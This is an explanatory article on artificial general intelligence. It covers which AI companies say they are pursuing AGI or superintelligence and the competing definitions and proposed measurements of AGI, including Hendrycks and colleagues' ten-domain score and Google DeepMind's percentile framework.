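# Artificial general intelligence as the goal of AI companies, and the idea of a society shared by humans and AI

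## What is artificial general intelligence, and which companies say they are building it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about the exact threshold and about whether any existing system has crossed it. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Several other frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, have named AGI or something beyond it as their goal. Some of the people involved expect that humans will then no longer be the most intelligent beings, and will live alongside AI systems or give way to them.

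### AGI, superintelligence and consciousness

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A chess program can beat every human player but be unable to draft a letter. An AGI could do both, along with most other mental work, from legal analysis to programming. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human capabilities "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". When discussing consequences, METR uses a stricter definition, under which AI can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months. A system that equaled an ordinary person on most mental tasks could meet the first definition but fail the second, because it might still be a poor replacement for an experienced engineer over half a year.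 Neither definition requires a body, and METR treats robots that could do nearly all physical work as something AGI might lead to later.

Breadth is separate from level of ability. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, Scientific American, September 2026) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text) were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything. Superhuman feats therefore do not amount to AGI if a different specialised program performs each one. A mediocre system with a wide range may better fit the word "general", though not the rest of the definition.

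Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Many researchers expect it to come after AGI, because they see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser. This is a reason to think superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't help predict how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take.

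People often confuse the two in everyday talk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now speak of AGI either mean superintelligence or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. The definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, whereas consciousness concerns whether it has any experience at all. A machine might in principle do all of a lawyer's work and feel nothing, so evidence that a system is highly capable is not in itself evidence that it is conscious. Nor does consciousness seem to require such abilities, since most people believe that mice feel pain. Consciousness matters a good deal for moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake, but a company could build AGI under every definition above without settling whether the system is conscious.

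### How the term reached the companies

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the name. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published an essay on the "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Such a machine would now be called a superintelligence. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better successor, which could design another. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument is weakest in assuming that each generation can find the next improvement. If improvements get harder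 faster than the machines get better, the process stalls.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" (as quoted by METR) and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They also had to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI's later definition is also based on whether AI can do the work of humans, but it refers to economically valuable work and leaves out military operations.

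Gubrud's usage did not spread. The term came back in the 2000s through a small group of researchers who thought their field had given up on its original ambition. AI had gone through one of its periodic slumps in the 1990s, and Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title for a collection of essays that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The term distinguished the group's goal from the specialised programs that most of their colleagues were writing.

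Legg carried the ambition into business. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the company, now Google DeepMind, still describes its beginnings as an interdisciplinary approach to "building general AI systems". Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis has said that part of the agreement was that DeepMind would go on pursuing general AI, a remark that Aguirre, in *Who’s Involved?*, includes in a list of companies with AGI ambitions. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that opposes the race to build AGI.)

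OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 specifically to develop AGI, according to Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest*. In 2019, OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. Co-founders Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that OpenAI needed the new structure mainly to raise more capital for developing AGI.

By January 2024 Meta was also pursuing AGI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a long-term vision of building general intelligence and releasing it openly. When The Verge asked him what he meant, he replied that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" and that breadth was what mattered to him. Axios observed that none of the companies in the race could say clearly what AGI was or how they would know they had it, although the few dissenters who chose the term had wanted to be more exact about their aim.

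### What each developer says now

The formal mission a company adopts and publishes is better evidence of its aim than an executive's offhand remark in an interview, and the two often differ.

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that says it is building AGI. Its 2018 Charter states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI undertakes to try to build AGI directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. On its *About* page, OpenAI states more bluntly, "We are building safe and beneficial AGI", and describes AGI as systems "that are generally smarter than humans". This definition omits autonomy and economic value, and gives no standard for judging what counts as "smarter". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that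 governs the business, also states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's chief executive repeated that sentence in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and added the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He warns against a future in which a small handful of companies control superintelligence. He uses "general AI" and "superintelligence" within a few lines of each other without distinguishing them.

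Google DeepMind treats AGI as an eventual goal. Its *Finding humour in AI* gives the company's mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", without mentioning generality. The company's About page does mention AGI, attributing the great transformation ahead to AI "and ultimately artificial general intelligence". A Google Cloud article describes AGI as systems that can match human intelligence "across a range of tasks", and adds that the goal "remains conceptual". "A range" is a much weaker requirement than METR's "vast majority", and many existing systems would meet it on a generous reading.

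Three developers now prefer to talk about superintelligence. One of them, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has never advertised anything else. Ilya Sutskever started the company after leaving OpenAI, and it describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans no intermediate products because it believes this will shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Its one-page mission statement contains neither the term AGI nor any account of how superintelligent the product must be. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in the company and would supply systems that raise its computing power about tenfold.

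Meta's Zuckerberg, who spoke of "general intelligence" in 2024, now promises "personal superintelligence" for everyone, in an essay that Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune on 10 August, the day it appeared. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicts that within a few years people will use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" to invent things, start businesses and improve their health. He describes an agent that works around the clock for one person. His own watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He also imagines a superintelligent lawyer for every litigant and a tutor with a doctorate in every subject. Only some of this would need a system well past human level, so the essay gives only a weak indication of how capable Meta means its systems to be. He is much clearer that individuals should direct them, and he rejects the idea of a single benevolent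 superintelligence that decides for everybody.

Microsoft came late because its deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the computation it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). When the restriction ended, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a Superintelligence Team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the team rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and is working towards "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and always serves people.

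Suleyman first explains superintelligence in the usual way, as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. But humanist superintelligence would "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on its autonomy. His leading example is a diagnostic system that, by Microsoft's figures, solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's published case challenges, against about 20 per cent for doctors at best. Such a system is superhuman but narrow, like a calculator. If Microsoft builds only systems like this, it will have produced neither AGI nor superintelligence as most people use the terms. However, Suleyman also wants an AI companion for everyone, which would be far more general.

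Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the term AGI in its statement of purpose and specifies no level of ability there. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company aims to build "frontier AI systems that are reliable, interpretable, and steerable", and its purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain "advanced AI" responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", his name for AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. Aguirre counts Anthropic among the companies that have explicitly said they intend to develop AGI or superintelligence, but acknowledges in the same entry that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. Still, the AI that Amodei describes and expects would more than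 meet the working definition of AGI.

The claim that xAI's goal is AGI rests chiefly on the word of Elon Musk, whose company it is, because its formal mission doesn't mention AGI. In July 2023, Musk said in a live audio discussion on Twitter that xAI would "build a good AGI" to try to understand the universe, as Fortune (2023) reported. xAI's *Our Mission* gave the formal mission as "Understand the Universe", through faster scientific discovery. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI, according to Quartz. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* states a more modest mission, "to build AI tools that assist researchers". SpaceX's own mission, which Fortune (2026) quotes from its stock-market filing, is to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", and it doesn't mention AGI either.

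Some Chinese companies also aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is to "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek has written on the software site GitHub of "our shared AGI goals". Alibaba has expressed confidence that stronger base models, combined with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a larger scale, "will propel us closer to achieving AGI". The South China Morning Post reported that Zhipu AI has worked on video generation as a route to AGI. These statements all come from Aguirre's list, which dates from about early 2025, and none of them is a formal mission statement. METR also counts DeepSeek among the companies that have stated an intention to build AGI. The evidence for Alibaba and Zhipu is thinner and may well be out of date.

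| Developer | Stated aim | Preferred term | Speaker and date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; try to build it directly | AGI | OpenAI, Charter, 2018; mission repeated by Altman, April 2026 | Formal mission |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, with AGI "ultimately" | AGI | Google DeepMind, undated company pages | Formal mission; AGI only in the company's description of itself |
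| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | "Advanced AI"; Amodei says "powerful AI" | Anthropic, undated company page | Formal purpose |
| Meta | Deliver superintelligence to everyone | "Personal superintelligence" | Zuckerberg, on Meta's website, August 2026 | Chief executive's essay |
| Microsoft | Build very capable AI that stays under human control | "Humanist superintelligence" | Suleyman, November 2025 | Division head's essay |
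| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Build AI tools that assist researchers | None; Musk said "AGI" in 2023 | SpaceXAI, undated company page | Formal mission |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence Inc., undated company page | Formal mission |
| DeepSeek | "Explore the essence of AGI" | AGI | Liang Wenfeng, by early 2025, in Aguirre's list | Chief executive's remark |
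| Alibaba | Get closer to AGI through stronger models and more training | AGI | Alibaba, by early 2025, in Aguirre's list | Company remark about research |

Of the seven Western developers, only OpenAI has AGI in its formal mission, but that doesn't necessarily mean that talk of an industry pursuing AGI is exaggerated. Safe Superintelligence has set itself the harder target of building superintelligence, and Zuckerberg wants to give superintelligence to billions of people. Companies that avoid the term "AGI" do so for different reasons, so its absence from a web page is poor evidence that a company is aiming lower.

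### Three meanings of "post-human"

Writers use "post-human" for at least three things, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

Transhumanists believe humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits, and they use the word "posthuman" for an enhanced human or a descendant of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for a being with at least one general capacity, such as healthy lifespan or cognition, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. People could become posthuman in this sense through drugs, implants or altered genes, and AI need not be involved.

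In the humanities the word is more often associated with philosophical posthumanism, a family of theories in which humans are not the privileged standard for judging mind, agency or value. Rosi Braidotti's *The Posthuman* (2013) is a well-known example. Such a theory is about how people ought to think about themselves, other animals and machines, and it could be right even if no one had ever built a computer.

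The remaining sense describes a world in which AI is the leading form of intelligence. People in such a world might have no implants, and they might all still believe that humans matter most. Suleyman argues against this prospect when he writes that his kind of AI should keep humanity "at the top of the food chain". Zuckerberg's position is harder to place, because he expects AI systems to become more capable than humans but also expects individual humans to keep directing them.

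This last sense is the one that matters for the companies' plans. From here on, a post-human society means one in which humans still live but are no longer the most capable minds. The term doesn't imply that such a society would be welcome or unwelcome, or specify whether humans or AI systems would hold power in it.

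## How is AGI defined, and how could it be measured?

Two people can agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined a typical claim that AGI has arrived, which is that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Tested against several kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up only where task performance was all that mattered. It failed under definitions based on Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, a profile of mental abilities, and learning efficiency. Under an economic definition the result was unclear, because there was too little evidence about how far AI replaces workers. Aguilera Briones notes that three well-known definitions refer to different quantities rather than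 giving different estimates of the same one. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it helps explain why the release of a better model rarely ends the argument.

Most serious definitions of AGI are based on one of five criteria: the paid work a system can do, how it performs against skilled people, its success across all possible environments, how efficiently it learns, or a profile of its mental abilities like one a psychologist might draw up for a patient.

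### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, quoted earlier, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that needs a person to direct every step, however good its output. "Outperform" means that matching humans is not enough. The plural "systems" allows for several specialised programs, such as one for bookkeeping and another for radiology, that together might do most paid work even though none is general. Physical work also seems to count, since the Charter makes no exception for it, whereas METR's stricter definition excludes it. If building, nursing and cooking count, AI may need capable robots to meet the Charter's definition.

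The Charter gives no way to measure this. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and a system that had mastered a few highly paid professions would score much higher by wages than by hours. A direct test would need a representative list of jobs and whole assignments from each, which the AI would do without help and experienced workers would also do for comparison. Employment figures are weaker evidence, because an employer may replace a clerk with a program that is worse but cheaper, or may keep a clerk because the law requires a human signature, even though a program could do the job better. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, doesn't count.

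Economic value is also a poor guide to intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This objection applies more strongly to the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used than to the Charter's definition, which requires AGI to do people's work better than they do.

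A harder problem is that the work that counts as economically valuable changes over time. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what they did. People don't regard farm machinery as a large step towards AGI, because workers moved to other jobs and what counted as economically valuable changed too. The same could happen with AI. When software takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people turn to work that software does badly or to services that customers want from a person. AI could then keep improving for decades without outperforming humans at most of the work that was valuable at the time. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a related complaint that evaluators would have to test a system against an ever-growing set of tasks. An evaluator could freeze the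 list of jobs at 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, but would then be testing AI against an economy that no longer exists. The rough idea would still be useful, because few people would argue about the exact list if AI did nine-tenths of the paid work of 2018 better than humans.

### Levels of performance and autonomy

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out several levels rather than a single threshold. It grades a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A chess program that no human can beat gets the top grade for performance, but only as a narrow system. The lowest level for general systems is "emerging" AGI, roughly on a par with an unskilled person. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the main levels above it: a "competent" AGI beats half of skilled people across a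 wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one beats 90 per cent of them, and a superintelligent one beats everybody. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, as people do when they plan or check their work.

Autonomy has a separate scale. At the low end people use the AI as a tool, further up they work with it as a collaborator, and at the top it acts on its own as an agent. The separation makes sense because people decide how much freedom to give a system, and they may give very little to a capable one. Under OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, a highly capable system that could do nothing without instructions would not be AGI.

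These levels are harder to reach than they sound because they compare AI with skilled people. Most adults can't translate Portuguese or read an X-ray, so a system could beat the median adult at both and still fall well short of the median translator or radiologist. Todd notes that employers hire specialists for most jobs, which is a good reason to use the stricter comparison when asking how AI will affect work.

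To place a system on the ladder properly, an evaluator would need to know the distribution of skilled people's results on each of many tasks. Nobody has collected those results for most tasks, so the placement depends a good deal on judgement. Google DeepMind rated the language models of 2023 "emerging", and Todd says the 2025 update of the paper still found no "competent" AGI.

### Success across every environment

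Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that mentions neither work nor humans. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ (mu), could be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that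 reproduces it on an agreed computer. Σ means adding up the results for every environment in E, and the sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, 2 to the power of minus K(μ). Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. The simpler one has a weight of 1/1,024 and the more complex one about a millionth. An agent that earns half the possible reward in each would add about 0.0005 to its score from the simple environment and 0.0000005 from the complex one. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, and an agent that has mastered one complex game but fails everywhere else scores close to zero.

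Nobody can compute this score exactly, because the set E is infinite and provably no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every input. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, acknowledges that working approximations exist but raises a more fundamental objection, that K(μ) depends on which computer serves as the reference. For any agent, one can choose a reference computer on which the environments that favour that agent have very short programs. Those environments then dominate the score, and the agent comes out as optimal. Bennett attributes the problem to evaluating software by itself. Whether an AI succeeds also depends on the hardware that runs it and the world around it, including the people who judge the result, so a change of hardware or surroundings can turn success into failure while the program stays the same.

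The formula also doesn't define a human level. It could in theory rank two agents, but someone would have to work out a person's Υ before calling one of them AGI. And it doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses, which matters a great deal to anyone building one. Bennett prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and would reserve the name AGI for a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

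### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet's 2019 definition draws heavily on Legg and Hutter's, but he argues that skill alone does not prove intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or write it into the program by hand. He instead measures "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two programs play chess equally well, but one practised for fifty million games and the other for fifty, Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent, provided that its programmers hadn't built in the knowledge that the first had to learn. By this definition, an AGI would acquire new skills at least as well as a person does.

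His ARC-AGI tests put part of this into practice with visual puzzles that people solve easily. In the earlier versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles, according to Aguilera Briones, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored well above that on a newer version of the test.

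Failure at such puzzles can have causes other than slow learning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that the models did much worse. People would hardly notice the difference, so the weakness may lie in how the models perceive the grid. A fuller test of Chollet's definition would use many kinds of unfamiliar tasks and require a complete account of each system's training, which companies seldom publish. Measuring learning efficiency also leaves out what a system can already do. A slow learner trained on the whole internet might be useful at once, before a much quicker learner had learned enough to do the same work.

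### A score modelled on intelligence tests

Psychologists have tested general intelligence in people for more than a century, but AI researchers have debated it largely without reference to that work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to connect the two. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and they took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. The theory came from statistical studies of which mental abilities correlate in people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three layers: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the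 broad abilities that concern smell, touch and bodily movement, and settled on ten domains, each worth ten points.

Each domain consists of narrower abilities, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. An assessor sets tasks of the specified kind, using the best tests available at the time, and decides whether the system can do them. Because there is no fixed exam, a company can't simply train its model on the answers, but two assessors may give the same system different scores.

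| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds; most visual tasks |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding false statements; some fluency |
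| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; scanning; half of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds; rhythm; musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times; comparisons; moving a pointer |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** | |

The zero for storage means that Hendrycks and colleagues found no lasting ability to learn from experience. A typical task is to recall the plot of a film the user showed the system last weekend. Developers work around this by feeding a model huge amounts of text at once, such as a whole codebase, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a missing ability, because the model still has to relearn its situation each time and the method breaks down over days or weeks.

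These results date from 2025, and in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also uses their original table. The 57 per cent figure therefore describes a model released in August 2025, and does not measure how far AI is from AGI now.

It wasn't a good measure of distance even then, because the points are not equally hard to earn. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott wrote that they expected ordinary engineering to supply most of what was missing. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 reached 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. But the best models did barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage would take a breakthrough.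 Adam Khoja, who is one of the definition's authors, gave his own estimate, which depends heavily on that breakthrough. He put the chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

### What one zero does to the total

The total of 57 is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, expressed as percentages, so a gain in one domain makes up for an equal loss in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this total can mislead, giving the example of a system that could score 90 per cent while unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

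The obvious remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 per cent. Its overall score would therefore fall from 57 per cent to zero, although the geometric mean of its other nine scores is about 58 per cent.

The geometric mean overcorrects. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its arithmetic total would have risen from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49 per cent. No sensible measure of general ability should depend so much on one point. Such a measure could also misrepresent people. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had a normal IQ, so a score that fell sharply because of his memory loss would have described him badly.

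Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looked for a compromise. He used a family of averages that includes both kinds:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here sᵢ is the system's percentage score in domain i, and n is the number of domains, in this case ten. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, in which weak domains lower the score more. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which they lower it further still. For very large negative values of p, only the weakest domain counts. Fourati defines his coherence score as the average of the formula's results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

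GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent. A gap in one domain lowers the score sharply, but not to zero. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90 per cent but a coherence score below 40 per cent. When Fourati simulated raising GPT-5's memory storage score alone from 0 to 30 per cent, its coherence score rose substantially, so a developer can raise the score by fixing the worst weakness first.

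Fourati used a slightly older total for GPT-5, 58 per cent instead of 57. He also replaced every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, so his table shows a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5 when the true figure is exactly 0. The 16 per cent depends on the tiny number he chose and is not a meaningful measure of the model.

The coherence score also depends on an arbitrary choice of range. GPT-5's score would have been nearly twice as high if Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1. He supports his choice by noting that the results resemble scores on difficult reasoning tests. Variants of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another test. But those percentages are shares of correct answers to particular questions, and there is no reason to expect them to match an average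 over ten domains. His measure gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67 per cent on a separate set of 17 benchmarks, but this does not show a leap from GPT-5's 24 per cent, because the tests were different and none of the 17 covered lasting memory.

Publishing all ten scores is a better way to handle the problem of gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

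### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Nobody gave a large sample of people the tests behind the 57 per cent score. The standard is a description of a well-educated adult, and a score of 100 means mastering every domain, which many real graduates have not done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that replaces this description with measurements of actual people. Google DeepMind published it in March 2026, and Shane Legg is a co-author.

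They begin with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, or taking in information from the senses
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and control of a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ideas

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would also study separately what a system tends to do, including how readily it takes risks.

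Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should be demographically representative of the population, except that everyone in it has at least finished secondary school. Finally, evaluators calculate the share of people the system beats in each faculty. If the system did better than 620 of 1,000 adults on the reasoning tasks, it would be at the 62nd percentile for reasoning.

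The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some things that most people can do. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues say even that system would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. Their median is also easier to beat than the one in *Levels of AGI*, because they compare systems with adults who finished school rather than with specialists.

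So far this is a plan, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In the company's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to design tests for these five abilities in a competition with $200,000 in prizes.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the inner workings and users never interact with the model alone. This disagreement could change the verdict on a real product. If a chatbot looks up yesterday's conversation in a database, Burnell and colleagues would give it credit for remembering, while Hendrycks and colleagues would see the database as a workaround for a missing ability. Testing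 the whole system gives a better idea of what a customer gets, but Burnell and colleagues admit that the same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it.

Both approaches also assume that a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine. Repeating a long list of digits backwards shows a capacity that helps a person with many other tasks, but a language model might do it in a way that helps with nothing else. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe results on one set of tasks from using it to predict results on other tasks, which needs its own evidence. The paper reports a case in which researchers ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires, and the ranking did not match how the models behaved in related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two ran in opposite directions. The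 questionnaires tested attitudes rather than ability, so reasoning scores may carry over better, but this would have to be tested.

### Are humans general, and should AI be?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the modern machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, raise a more basic objection to all definitions that measure AGI against humans. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution fitted people for a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general only because they can't perceive what they are missing. Bats, for example, find their way by echo, which people do badly if at all. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but they say he is good at chess only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

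In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

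They have the stronger argument in that exchange, but it undermines the concept of AGI less than they suppose. A definition such as Hendrycks and colleagues' requires only that the human range of abilities is wide and worth matching, not that humans can learn everything. If "general" overstates that range, the name can change and the measurements stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and insist that the name of a field's goal matters, since a field that treats humans as the model of generality may aim only to imitate them. That is a fair warning about goals, and other critics go further and call AGI a harmful one, but it is a weak criticism of a measuring scale.

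They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem holds when every possible problem counts equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula gives far more weight to simple environments, and the problems people care about are full of patterns. So the theorem doesn't rule out a system that can handle a very wide range of problems.

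Their more persuasive argument is that a system with limited computing power and training data has to divide them among its tasks, and that training on one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made its advance by concentrating on a single scientific problem. Goldfeder and colleagues see no reason why the same AI should also fold laundry. They would replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that could adapt until it exceeded humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Evaluators would judge it by how quickly it learned new skills rather than by a checklist of what it could already do.

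A checklist goes out of date once a model masters it, but speed of learning can keep improving, and researchers can measure it on newly invented tasks. This definition also avoids pretending that human level is a natural endpoint. The idea is close to Chollet's, as the paper acknowledges, but it drops the word "general" and the human benchmark.

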